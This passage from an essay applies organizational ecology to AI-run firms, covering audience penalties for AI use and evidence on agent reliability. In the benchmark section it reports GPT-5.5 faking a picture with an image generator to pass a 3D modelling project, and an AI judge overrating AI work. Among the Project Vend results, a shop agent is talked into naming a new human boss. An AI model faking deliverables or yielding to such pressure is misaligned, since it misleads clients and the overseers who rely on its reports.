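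Large firms have therefore not ignored AI, and resource rigidity is not their main problem. The flat profit figure could be the bottom of a J-curve, a sign of routine rigidity, or the result of competition forcing firms to pass their savings on to customers. Surveys at two dates cannot distinguish between these explanations. They also cover only surviving firms, so they cannot show whether firms without AI are closing.

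Showing that AI is competence-destroying in an industry such as translation would require three kinds of evidence. First, agencies founded without experienced translators would have to match the quality of established ones, as judged by clients who did not know which agency had done the work. Second, established agencies would have to gain less than new ones from the same spending on AI. If they gained more, AI would be enhancing their skills. Third, the death rate of older agencies would have to rise relative to that of new ones, after allowing for the usual liability of newness.

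Even then, established agencies might survive because of their complementary assets, such as long-term contracts or security clearances for confidential documents. Researchers would have to measure these assets separately from translation skill, since an agency could keep its clients through a clearance even after losing its advantage in translation.

It also matters how easily an established firm can acquire the new skills. *From Old Competence Destruction to New Competence Access*, which compares two technological shifts in the discovery of cancer drugs, argues that the loss of old skills alone does not determine how incumbents' research will fare against that of entrants. AI looks favorable to incumbents in this respect. A translation agency can rent a leading AI model by the month, whereas a drug company moving into an unfamiliar branch of biology may need new laboratories and years of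 hiring. But start-ups can rent the same model, so it gives neither side an advantage. Knowledge of how to reorganize work around the model remains scarce, and start-ups that build their structure around AI from the beginning have less to undo.

The evidence so far does not show an overall gain for either incumbents or newer firms. Older manufacturers lost more from early AI adoption, which favors younger ones, but the largest companies are expanding their use of AI agents and have the cash to get through a period of losses. Neither the factory data nor the surveys compare the survival of incumbents with that of start-ups founded around AI.

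## Audience categories and the penalty for leaving them

A start-up built around AI has no old structure to undo, but customers, investors and regulators still have to accept it as a proper translation agency or law firm. Hannan and Freeman noted in 1977 that an organization can lose legitimacy by changing, and Hannan later made outsiders' judgments central to the theory.

On this later account, some inertia comes from outside the organization. A firm with perfectly flexible routines might still avoid a change that would make it look like a poor example of its kind.

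### From category to lost appeal

Researchers used to treat "bank" and "hospital" as classes that they defined themselves. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll, in *Logics of Organization Theory* (2007), argued that audiences construct these categories. An audience here means everyone who takes an interest in a kind of producer and controls something it needs, such as customers, investors, employees, regulators and critics. The argument goes roughly as follows:

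1. Audience members give similar producers or products a common label, such as "Western" or "microbrewery".
2. They attach a schema to the label, which covers the features that matter and the values those features may take. A Western has a moral hero who is good with guns and horses, a greedy antagonist, and gunfights or cattle drives. When people largely agree on the schema, it works as a category code, meaning what they expect of any member.
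3. They judge how well each producer fits. Membership is a matter of degree, so *High Noon* is a full member of the Western category and *Blazing Saddles* a partial one.
4. A producer that breaks the code fits less well and so appeals less. If the code has moral force, or if two categories define themselves against each other, the audience may punish the violation sharply.
5. A producer with less appeal attracts less money, labor and support, and is more likely to fail.

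A producer's appeal also depends on its own effort. Hsu, Hannan and Koçak (2009), in *Multiple Category Memberships in Markets*, combined the audience's view of fit with engagement, their term for the work of learning an audience's tastes and presenting the product to suit them. A producer needs both fit and engagement to appeal to anyone. They assumed that every producer has a fixed amount of each to spread over the categories it enters.

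The theory has no rule for combining fit and engagement, but multiplying them is a simple possibility. A specialist with full fit and full engagement in one category then scores 1. A producer split evenly between two categories has half the fit and half the engagement in each, so it scores 0.25 in each and 0.5 in total. If only fit or only engagement were divided, it would score 0.5 in each category, losing to a specialist in either one but matching a specialist's total. The penalty for spanning categories therefore depends on whether both are divided.

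The penalty for poor fit is a content effect, because it comes from the producer's position rather than the process of moving there. It should last as long as the audience keeps its schema. A firm founded between two categories should suffer this penalty as much as a firm that moves there, so studies of category spanning are only indirect evidence about the danger of change.

### Stock analysts

*The Categorical Imperative* (Zuckerman 1999) tested the idea on public American firms between 1985 and 1994. In the stock market, firms are the products, industries are the categories and securities analysts are the critics. Analysts specialize by industry, so food analysts may not cover a company that makes both breakfast cereal and industrial solvents. Zuckerman argued that this lack of coverage reflects confusion about what the company is and should lower demand for its shares. He found that the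 less the specialists in a firm's industries covered it, the lower its share price was.

Zuckerman (1999) became a standard citation for the claim that markets penalize firms that don't fit established categories, but it has not held up well. Goldfarb and Yan (2021), in *Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) categorical imperative*, could not reproduce two of the three sets of results. Using data that Zuckerman shared, they traced the difference to a coding error in the original and to differences between databases of analysts. The results were also not robust when they varied the analysis across many plausible assumptions and applied it to a later period. They concluded that there is too little evidence to advise firms to seek coverage from specialist analysts.

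Even a robust discount would have been hard to interpret, because analysts may avoid companies whose prospects look poor. Poor prospects would then explain both the low price and the missing coverage.

### Films

Films are easier to study because critics and directories rather than studios usually assign their genres. In *Jacks of all trades and masters of none*, Hsu (2006) examined 949 American films released between 2000 and 2003. She counted how many of 17 genres three online film directories assigned to each film, and controlled for budget, star power, the number of opening screens and other influences.

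By her estimates, doubling a film's number of genres increased the number of reviews from professional critics by about 32 percent and lowered their average rating by about 0.7 points on a ten-point scale. Users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb) also gave such films lower ratings, by about 0.4 points.

Hsu thought the ratings fell because audiences could not tell what these films were. She measured agreement between each pair of directories by dividing the number of genres both assigned by the number either assigned, then averaged the results. For *Zoolander*, two directories listed comedy and the third listed comedy and crime, so agreement was two thirds. For *Swordfish*, the three directories listed six different genres in total, and agreement was one sixth. Once Hsu included agreement in the model, the number of genres no longer had a significant effect on ratings, while agreement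 had a large one.

Part of this result comes from the measures used. Hsu counted a genre if any directory listed it, so disagreement among directories raises the count. *Swordfish* has six genres largely because the directories disagreed. A muddled film may also be both hard to classify and bad, in which case its low ratings are accurate.

For the 2009 study, Hsu and her coauthors used a measure that handles disagreement better. They weighted each genre by the share of directories that assigned it, converted the weights into shares $s_i$ that add up to 1, and calculated the film's width:

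$$w = 1 - \sum_i s_i^2$$

A film that every directory calls a Western and nothing else has a width of 0. *Zoolander* would have shares of 0.75 for comedy and 0.25 for crime, and so a width of 0.375. The 398 films in the study, released in 2002 and 2003, had an average width of 0.555.

Hsu and colleagues found that wider films got lower ratings and earned less. Rigoglioso (2009), in a summary for Stanford's business school, reported that films in a single genre grossed roughly 40 percent more than films of average width. The published estimates imply a larger gap. A single-genre film would gross about 58 percent more in the model that doesn't control for the popularity of particular genres, and about 3.2 times as much in the model that does.

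However, Hsu's earlier study found no significant effect on box office receipts. Its results were compatible with anything from about 45 percent less revenue to 50 percent more when the number of genres doubled. The two studies cover overlapping years and use the same directories, so the conclusion about revenue depends heavily on how genre breadth is measured and which films are included. In both studies, films spanning more genres get lower ratings.

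### Sellers on eBay

The same 2009 paper covers 1,444 eBay auctions that ended on August 31, 2001, in 23 categories such as dolls, coins, digital cameras and Elvis memorabilia. About half ended in a sale. Hsu and colleagues compared sellers who listed in one category with those who listed in several, on that day and over the previous 17 months. They controlled for each seller's reputation score and number of listings. The table applies their estimates to a seller who would have a 50 percent chance of a sale as a specialist.

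| Seller's categories | Odds of a sale, relative to a specialist | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|
| One on the day, one in the past | 1.00 | 50% |
| Several on the day, one in the past | 0.56 | 36% |
| One on the day, several in the past | 0.59 | 37% |
| Several on the day, several in the past | 0.33 | 25% |

This seems to be partly because sellers in several categories put less effort into each one. Sellers who were active in several categories that day were less likely to use the abbreviations and quality grades that collectors look for, such as "MS64" for a coin. A quality grade in the title nearly doubled the odds of a sale. But accounting for these titles hardly reduced the disadvantage of listing in several categories, so either the disadvantage had other causes or the titles reflected only a small part of the sellers' effort.

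The study's most useful test concerns sellers' past listings, which buyers could look up. In some categories, many bidders had usernames like "elvis*fan" or "trainman1", a sign that they identified with the hobby. A history of selling in several categories made no difference where no bidders had such names, but cut the odds of a sale by more than 70 percent where about 20 percent did, the highest share in the data. Differences in sellers' experience and repeat customers did not account for this, so committed collectors apparently cared about the seller as well as the item.

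The sellers chose their own categories, though, so some of the gap may come from differences in what they sold. Someone clearing out an attic will list in many categories and may have little that collectors want.

### Craft beer

In American brewing, the category code covers how a product is made. The United States had 43 brewing firms in 1983 and more than 1,400 by mid-2000, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Glenn Carroll and Anand Swaminathan attributed this growth to resource partitioning. Large brewers competed for the middle of the market, and the winners found it too costly to serve the edges, which left room for small specialists.

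The large brewers tried to enter the specialty market once they saw it doubling every year. Some of their beers were as good as the small brewers' and sometimes more consistent, yet they could not stop the small firms from growing. Drinkers of craft beer wanted it to come from a small, independent producer. Some large brewers therefore hid their links to their specialty labels or had other companies brew for them, and craft enthusiasts worked to expose those links.

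This fits poorly with the 1984 assumption that selection favors reliability, because the more consistent producer lost customers because of its identity. Success can also threaten a craft brewer's standing. UC Davis' *Research Offers Caution for Craft Breweries* reports that an authentic identity with local consumers is one of the key ingredients of success, so Swaminathan advised owners to be careful about expanding.

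What audiences expect of organizations in a category differs by place and industry. In Hong Kong, Carroll and Swaminathan found that people did not romanticize traditional brewing, because they associated home brewing with uneven quality and poor hygiene. In the airline industry, small carriers such as American Eagle advertise their ties to a much larger company.

### When breaking the code costs little or pays

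Hsu and colleagues limited their claims. A fruit seller who stocks apples, oranges and bananas is probably at no disadvantage to one who sells a single kind of apple, because the mix doesn't confuse buyers. Large firms may also escape the penalty if they can afford specialists in every category.

Later work on films suggests that the penalty is narrower than the early studies implied. Research summarized by Linköping University finds it only among major films that combine culturally distant genres. If that is right, an expensive science fiction Western could face the penalty, but a romantic comedy would not.

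Other studies found that the penalty depends on the audience. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Elizabeth Pontikes (2012) studied the market labels that American software companies used from 1990 to 2002. Companies with ambiguous labels appealed less to customers, who use labels to find and compare products. But they appealed more to venture capitalists, who hope to profit from markets that do not exist yet and may think a vague label leaves a company free to adapt. Ambiguity could therefore help a young firm raise money even as it puts off customers, and the firm could survive until the money runs out.

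In *Border Crossing* (2005), Hayagreeva Rao, Philippe Monin and Rodolphe Durand showed that a category's code can also break down. They studied elite French chefs between 1970 and 1997, when classical and nouvelle cuisine were rivals. Critics downgraded chefs who borrowed from the other camp, but the penalty shrank as more chefs did the same. High-status chefs started the borrowing, others imitated them, and critics eventually accepted the new boundaries.

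A chef, unlike a film, exists before and after crossing a category boundary, so this study comes closer than the others to testing inertia theory's claim about change. Its results support the claim that changing brings a penalty, but the size of the penalty depended on how many others had already changed.

### Is human judgment part of the code?

For AI-run operations, the theory's question is whether people expect a law firm, hospital, newspaper or artist to rely on human judgment, in the way that craft drinkers expect a small brewer. Clients might also object to AI because they think the work will be worse. That objection should disappear once the work is demonstrably good, while an objection based on the code could remain. (Lawyers and doctors also have legal duties that apply whatever their clients think.)

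The broadest evidence on disclosure comes from Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025). Across thirteen experiments, people trusted someone who disclosed using AI less than someone who did not. The roles included professors, managers, analysts, designers and an investment fund. Disclosure lowered trust by about 16 percent for a professor who used AI for grading and about 20 percent for a graphic designer. Schilke and Reimann attributed the drop to legitimacy, meaning that people saw the use of AI as less proper. This is close to what category theory would predict, though participants judged individuals or firms described to them and mostly had nothing at stake.

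They also found that trust fell further when someone else exposed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it. This puts firms in the same dilemma as the large brewers. Suppose a firm would lose 10 percent of its customers if it disclosed its use of AI and 25 percent if it were exposed. If it cares only about keeping customers, it will hide its use of AI when it thinks the chance of discovery is below 40 percent.

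In *"Or they could just not use it?"*, a survey experiment in the United States by Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon, readers trusted real AI-generated news articles less when a label disclosed that AI had produced them, even though they did not rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. The penalty looks more like a response to a broken code than a judgment of quality. It was largest among people who already trusted the news more and knew more about journalism, much as the eBay penalty was largest among committed collectors. It mostly disappeared when the article listed its sources, so readers may care more about being able to check an article than about whether a person wrote it.

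Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde (2024, *Nature Medicine*) showed 2,280 people identical medical advice and varied only its stated source. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when it was attributed to an AI system than when it was attributed to a doctor. The same happened when it was attributed to a doctor working with AI, so having a human involved did not remove the penalty.

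Human judgment seems a weaker part of the code for law firms, at least among people who are not lawyers. In *Objection Overruled!*, Eike Schneiders and colleagues (2025) asked people how willing they would be to act on legal advice from a lawyer or a language model. People preferred the model's advice when they did not know the source, but were about equally willing to follow either when they knew it. A company buying advice on a merger may judge differently, because it also pays for a firm's reputation and for someone to blame.

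The maker's identity plausibly matters most in the arts, since many buyers want a link to a particular person. But the evidence on how people spend their money is less clear than the evidence on what they think of the work.

### What people say and what they buy

Martin Abel, an economist at Bowdoin College, reported an experiment in 2025 in which more than 650 Americans read the first half of a short story written by ChatGPT. Half were told that an AI had written it, and the rest that it was by a well-known author. Those told it was by an AI rated the story as more predictable and less authentic. But both groups offered to give up about the same amount of their study payment, or to spend about the same time on a dull task, to read the ending. Afterward, almost 40 percent of participants said they would have paid less for a story by an AI.

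In this case the penalty appeared in ratings and in what people said they would do, but not in what they did. The test favored the AI story, though, because everyone had already read half of it and had an unfinished plot to resolve, unlike a customer choosing between two unread books.

A field experiment with real purchases found the opposite. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Xueming Luo and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to sales calls from a chatbot or a human. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot said at the start of the call that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80 percent.

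The two results are compatible because a disclosure at the start of an unwanted sales call gives people an easy reason to hang up, while Abel's readers already knew they liked the story enough to continue. People seem to punish AI use most when they have to judge the product before trying it, as law firm clients and hospital patients usually must. If so, the penalty in those fields could be larger than story experiments suggest.

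Labels that certify human work are another way to study real purchases. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in January 2025. Publishers choose which books carry such a mark, so higher sales of marked books would be weak evidence that the mark itself increases sales. To test that, a bookshop would have to show the mark to a random half of its online customers and compare what the two halves buy at the same price.

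### Will the penalty shrink?

The penalty may shrink as people become used to a practice. Critics became more lenient toward French chefs as borrowing spread. Luo and colleagues found that customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly when told they were dealing with a chatbot. Schilke and Reimann found a smaller trust penalty among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, though it did not disappear.

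The two AI studies compare different people at one time, and people who like technology may always have been more forgiving. To show that the penalty shrinks, researchers would have to repeat the same experiment with similar samples every year. Even if the average penalty shrinks, some customers may not change their minds. If 60 percent of customers now avoid AI-written work and 10 percent still do in ten years, the penalty will have almost disappeared for a mass-market firm, but not for one that sells mainly to that 10 percent.

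Brewing suggests that such a group may sustain many firms. Craft beer gained its meaning partly because industrial beer had taken over the middle of the market. Human-made work could likewise become a distinct category once most work is no longer human-made. Suppose 100,000 people buy illustrations each year and 95,000 stop caring who draws them. One AI-based company might serve all 95,000, while the other 5,000 support fifty illustrators with a hundred customers each. Nearly all the producers would then be human, though they would serve only 5 percent of the customers.

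## Whether AI-run operations are reliable and reproducible

Customers who don't care whether a person or a machine does the work still want it done on time and to the usual standard. An AI-run insurer or print shop therefore has to be reliable even if no category code counts against it.

The quality of its work can vary over time, as when an insurer settles a claim correctly on Monday and gets an identical one wrong on Friday. It can also vary across producers, as when two AI-run insurers treat the same claim differently. Reproducibility concerns the firm's structure, which in an AI-run firm mostly takes the form of written instructions, access permissions and rules about which agent hands work to which. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database.)

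Nobody appears to have followed a population of AI-run firms and estimated its death rate. The evidence comes from benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) and from a few systems doing real work, mostly inside the companies that build them.

### Why average success rates mislead

Two agents might each settle 90 percent of an insurer's claims correctly. If the first always fails on the same tenth of claims, such as those with handwritten receipts, the insurer can send those to a clerk and trust the agent with the rest. It can't do this with the second agent if that agent has a one in ten chance of failing on any claim.

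If each agent handles every claim eight times, the first gets all eight right for 90 percent of claims, while the second does so for only 43 percent, because 0.9 to the eighth power is about 0.43. The same calculation applies to a job with eight steps that must all go right.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore reports the average success rate and the share of tasks that an agent completes on every repeated run. The first agent would score 90 percent on both.

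The best-known measure of AI progress is also an average. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a time horizon as the length of task at which an agent should succeed with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Most headlines use the 50 percent horizon. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, its 50 percent horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes, according to the forum user tdko. For Claude Opus 4.6, as of February 2026, the two horizons were 14.5 hours and just over one hour.

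METR's method assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls in a straight line as the logarithm of task length rises. For GPT-5, the two published horizons imply

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.815\,\ln\frac{137}{t}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success and $t$ is the task's length in minutes. The table extends this line to the success rates a business might need.

| Success rate required | Longest task for GPT-5 | Chance of eight successes in a row |
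|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 0.4% |
| 80% | 25 minutes | 17% |
| 90% | about 9 minutes | 43% |
| 99% | about half a minute | 92% |

The last two rows are extrapolations and could be far off. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped the straight-line assumption and reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, length barely affected how hard they were for AI. In that range, a small change in the success rate changes the horizon a lot.

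The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) adopted a new set of tasks, GPT-5's 50 percent horizon rose by 55 percent, although the model had not changed. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter when an agent has to work visually on a computer screen, which would cut a two-hour horizon to between one and three minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the growth rate of horizons is robust, but that plausible errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

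A time horizon also cannot distinguish the two insurance agents, because an agent has the same 50 percent horizon whether it always solves the same half of the tasks of that length or solves each of them half the time.

### Running the same task five times

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured the variation between runs directly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and combining it with the contents of a file. The other simulates airline customer service, and they used only the 26 tasks whose answers other researchers had verified. Each agent attempted every task five times.

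Each task's consistency score is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that succeeded, and the overall score is the average across tasks. With five runs per task, five successes score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. This fits Hannan and Freeman's definition of reliability, under which an organization can be reliable but mediocre.

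Consistency was low for all the models. Overall reliability, which also covers how well agents cope with disturbances and how well they predict their own success, improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy improved much more. The reliability gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on the general tasks.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a problem and so varies more from run to run. Upgrading to a more capable model may therefore raise both the average quality of a firm's work and its variance, which can leave the firm worse off if its customers mainly want to avoid failures.

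The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order. The time and computing they used also varied widely, especially on the general tasks. The variation in time matters for the theory because reliability includes timeliness. The agents handled simulated tool failures well, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded an instruction. An airline's customers will rarely phrase a request the same way, so the service could vary even if the software gave identical answers to identical words.

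Some results were more encouraging. Recent models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence matched their success rates better. The most common violation in customer service was a wrong charge or refund.

Five runs are too few to prove high reliability, because an agent with a true success rate of 55 percent has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all five. The study also used a single software setup for each benchmark and did not cover later models such as OpenAI's Astra.

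More importantly for the theory, the study did not test people on the same tasks. Selection favors organizations that are more reliable than their competitors, and an airline's human staff may also answer the same question differently from one day to the next. The study shows that agents vary a lot, but not that they vary more than call center staff.

How much variation is acceptable depends on whether anyone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a proposal from October 2026, recommends repeated runs before a financial firm approves an agent, with minimum results set in advance. To be 95 percent confident that an agent succeeds at least 90 percent of the time on a given kind of task,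 a firm would need 29 runs without a failure. To be equally confident of a 99 percent success rate, it would need 299.

### Work that paying clients would accept

Benchmarks usually use short tasks that a computer can grade. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead uses 240 freelance projects, mostly collected from people who had already done them for pay. The projects included product designs, animations, floor plans and data analysis. Half took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. Human evaluators compared each AI system's result with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

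When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, reported 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Fable 5 the following year. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, put the July figure at 16.1 percent. Some of the increase may come from better tools and larger budgets, since the newer agents had 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticized drafts.

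A firm that sold Fable 5's work without checking it would still disappoint about five clients in six. Human freelancers fail too, but the comparison doesn't show this because the evaluators measured every agent against a successful piece of human work. A fairer test would be to hire new freelancers for the same projects and grade their work the same way.

Agents' success rate did not fall as projects got longer. They failed at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finished in minutes some that would take a person hours. So outside coding, a firm cannot expect to become reliable just by giving its agents shorter tasks.

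The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3 percent. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to model in 3D, and a reviewer had to open the 3D file to notice the fake. A firm that relies on AI to inspect AI's work could therefore greatly overestimate the work's quality.

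Even these projects are simpler than running a business. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks come with clear instructions and mostly stand alone, so high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole job. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added longer and more open-ended tasks and found models weaker where success takes judgment. For example, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Decisions about what to sell or whom to hire also take judgment, so reliability on tasks with checkable answers probably overstates how reliably AI would make them.

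### How much help agents need inside AI companies

The best evidence from everyday work comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on September 6, 2026. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether the tasks its researchers gave to coding agents succeeded and how long each would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in the six months before the report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

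If interventions come at random and half of all six-hour tasks need none, one occurs about every nine hours of human-equivalent work on average. A forty-hour task would then have a 1 percent chance of finishing without one. This rough extrapolation suggests that agents that do well with occasional help could rarely finish a week's work alone.

The figure does not show how often the help was essential, because a researcher may step in to fix a serious error or because she has changed her mind about what she wants. OpenAI also left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. By mid-August, agent use in OpenAI's research organization had risen to 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, but eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI had not shown a matching rise in scientific output.

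More recent reports support this. METR spent August to October 2026 reviewing internal data at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff told METR that AI was advancing research mainly by assisting people rather than by working fully autonomously. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful before the public version was released. Naam argued in November, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that the 80 percent horizon on real work inside OpenAI had grown far more slowly since June than benchmark-based forecasts implied. One possible reason is that researchers give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

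These companies have expert users and strong reasons to automate. If they still rely on people to steer multi-hour tasks, other firms are unlikely to be running reliably without such help.

### Shops run by AI

In a few trials, AI has run a whole business. In the first phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small office shop in San Francisco. Anthropic describes the shop as a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. The model managed the stock and set the prices. It lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss.

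In the second phase, Claudius ran on newer models and could see what each item had cost. It also had a customer database, a web browser and an AI chief executive to report to. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them. Anthropic compared procedures to institutional memory, which is close to how Hannan and Freeman viewed routines.

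The chief executive was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80 percent after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. In one message, it miscalculated the gap to a sales target as $12,287.25, when its own figures implied $12,350.80.

The shop's authority structure was also easy to disrupt. During a vote on the chief executive's name, an employee convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for one option. Claudius then announced that a staff member named Mihir had been elected the actual chief executive, and the people running the trial had to reinstate the AI chief executive. A human shop assistant would be unlikely to accept a new boss because of a chat message. By Hannan and Freeman's standard, the shop failed to reproduce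 its structure from one day to the next.

The trial cannot show what made the shop profitable, because the model, tools and instructions all changed during the second phase. Employees also grew tired of pressing for deals, which may explain some of the improvement. People still delivered goods, stocked shelves and helped the agents out of awkward situations, and Claudius had to check with a person before buying anything.

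Andon Labs later opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store run by an AI agent called Luna. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reports that Luna handles hiring, inventory, pricing and suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and restock shelves. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that Luna ordered too many candles. One founder told Leib (2026), in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent*, that the aim is to learn how AI models behave in situations that may become common. These are early reports about one store, so they cannot show how much quality varies over the years or between shops.

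### Identical software, different output

Software can give different results even when nobody has changed it. Rabanser and colleagues set each model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero wherever they could. A model should then always pick the most likely next word, but results still varied. One cause is rounding. A computer that keeps four digits calculates 10,000 + 1 − 10,000 as 0 if it adds first, because it rounds 10,001 to 10,000, and as 1 if it subtracts first. The order can depend on how many other customers are using the same servers. A tiny difference can change one word, which may change everything after it.

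A firm with its own servers could in principle remove this variation by fixing the order of the calculations, but its customers would still phrase the same request differently.

### Changes imposed by suppliers

Most firms rent their models, and suppliers update and eventually withdraw them on their own schedules. For an AI-run firm, an update or withdrawal could amount to a change of core technology. The firm's instructions and checks may be designed around the old model's mistakes, and the new model may make different ones.

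If replacing a model had the same effect as a reset in the earlier example, and a firm did it every two years, only 39 of 1,000 new firms would survive twenty years, against 223 if they never reorganized. But a replacement probably does not reset the whole clock, since the firm keeps its customers, contracts and records. If the new model passes the firm's tests on the first day, the replacement may do no harm at all.

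OpenAI's September report shows what can happen when a model suddenly becomes harder to use. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted its own researchers' work with Astra over possible cyber risks. In the following week, the computing power that the affected research assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but work on other models offset about 85 percent of that decline. These figures don't measure the quality of the results, and OpenAI had several other models of its own. A firm that rents a single model could lose it just as suddenly and have nothing ready to replace it.

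### When many firms share one model

If every insurer uses the same model, quality may vary little among them. Hannan and Freeman would count this as reliability, but it also means the insurers can fail together.

Suppose each of 100 firms has a 2 percent chance a year of a fatal error. If the errors are independent, about 18 of the firms fail within ten years. If all the firms depend on one model and the error lies in that model, there is an 82 percent chance that none fails within ten years and an 18 percent chance that they all do. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but a researcher who followed the firms that share a model for a decade would probably see no failures and conclude that AI-run firms were extremely safe.

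Using several suppliers would help only partly. METR's January note on the limits of time horizons also says that different models' performance is correlated, meaning that the same tasks tend to be hard for competing models.

The same problem arises inside a firm when one AI checks another. Suppose an agent makes an error in 10 percent of cases. If an independent checker misses a tenth of the errors, 1 percent of cases still go wrong. If the checker shares the agent's blind spots and misses half of the errors, 5 percent do. In Project Vend, the AI shopkeeper and its AI chief executive ran on the same model, and Anthropic noted that they shared many blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts.

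### Why software might reproduce a structure better than people do

A firm staffed by people has to rebuild part of its structure whenever someone leaves, because the replacement must learn whom to ask, what to check and when to refuse. An AI agent does not resign or retire, and its instructions stay the same until someone changes them.

Unlike human routines, stored instructions do not decay when nobody uses them. An AI-run insurer could keep separate instructions for floods, test them every month on old claims, and switch to them within an hour of a storm.

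Copying could also reduce the liability of newness. A new branch of an AI-run firm could start with exactly the same roles, permissions and checks as the original. It would still have to win over customers and lenders, but the internal part of the liability might largely disappear.

Software can also enforce a division of labor more strictly than rules can. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a document-writing system with separate AI agents for drafting, checking facts and judging the argument. The software prevents the agent that judges the argument from opening the sources, whereas a human reviewer told not to open them could do so anyway. Across 474 small projects, the fact-checker classified 52 percent of the drafts as fabricated and sent them back, and the system completed 69 percent of the projects. These results come from one working system without a comparison group,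 and all its agents used the same family of models. They show that such a structure can catch many errors, but not that few errors remained at the end.

Checking and retrying can also greatly increase reliability. Suppose each of the eight steps from earlier succeeds 90 percent of the time, a checker catches nine out of ten failures without false alarms, and the agent retries once after each caught failure. The chance of completing all eight steps then rises from 43 to 86 percent. Retrying works only if the second attempt can succeed where the first failed, so it would help the agent that fails at random but not the one that always fails on handwritten receipts.

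Software may also weaken the link between reproducibility and inertia, which exists partly because members defend the existing structure. Software agents have no careers to protect, and a firm could replace their instructions overnight, then restore the old ones exactly if the change went badly. If that is right, an AI-run firm could be reliable without being inert, and selection for reliability would not produce inertia among such firms. This would challenge the theory much more seriously than a finding that AI is too unreliable to run a firm.

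So far, firms can copy the structure of an AI-run operation more easily than its behavior. An AI system given the same instructions can produce different results on identical tasks, so a perfectly reproducible structure may still be unreliable. The 1984 theory allows for this, but the 1994 formalization does not, because in it reliability and reproducibility imply each other.

Copies also diverge as they work. Each branch of an AI-run firm would collect its own notes, customers and exceptions, and some of these could override the original instructions, as the vote did at Anthropic's shop. The firm could limit this by defining authority through access permissions that no conversation can change. It could also run a model stored on its own computers, so that a supplier could not change it. But keeping an old model while competitors adopt better ones would make the firm inert.

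A direct test would run identical copies of an AI-run shop in several places and check whether their results vary more or less than those of shops with human managers. Anthropic came close to running such copies when it opened branches of its shop in New York and London, but it published the profits of all the locations combined, which doesn't show how much they varied.

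## Whether AI-run operations can account for their actions

An AI-run insurer could settle claims as consistently as its rivals and still be unable to say why it turned one down. Hannan and Freeman expected governments, lenders and other powerful backers to want an account as well as steady work. For such a firm, accountability could mean any of three things:

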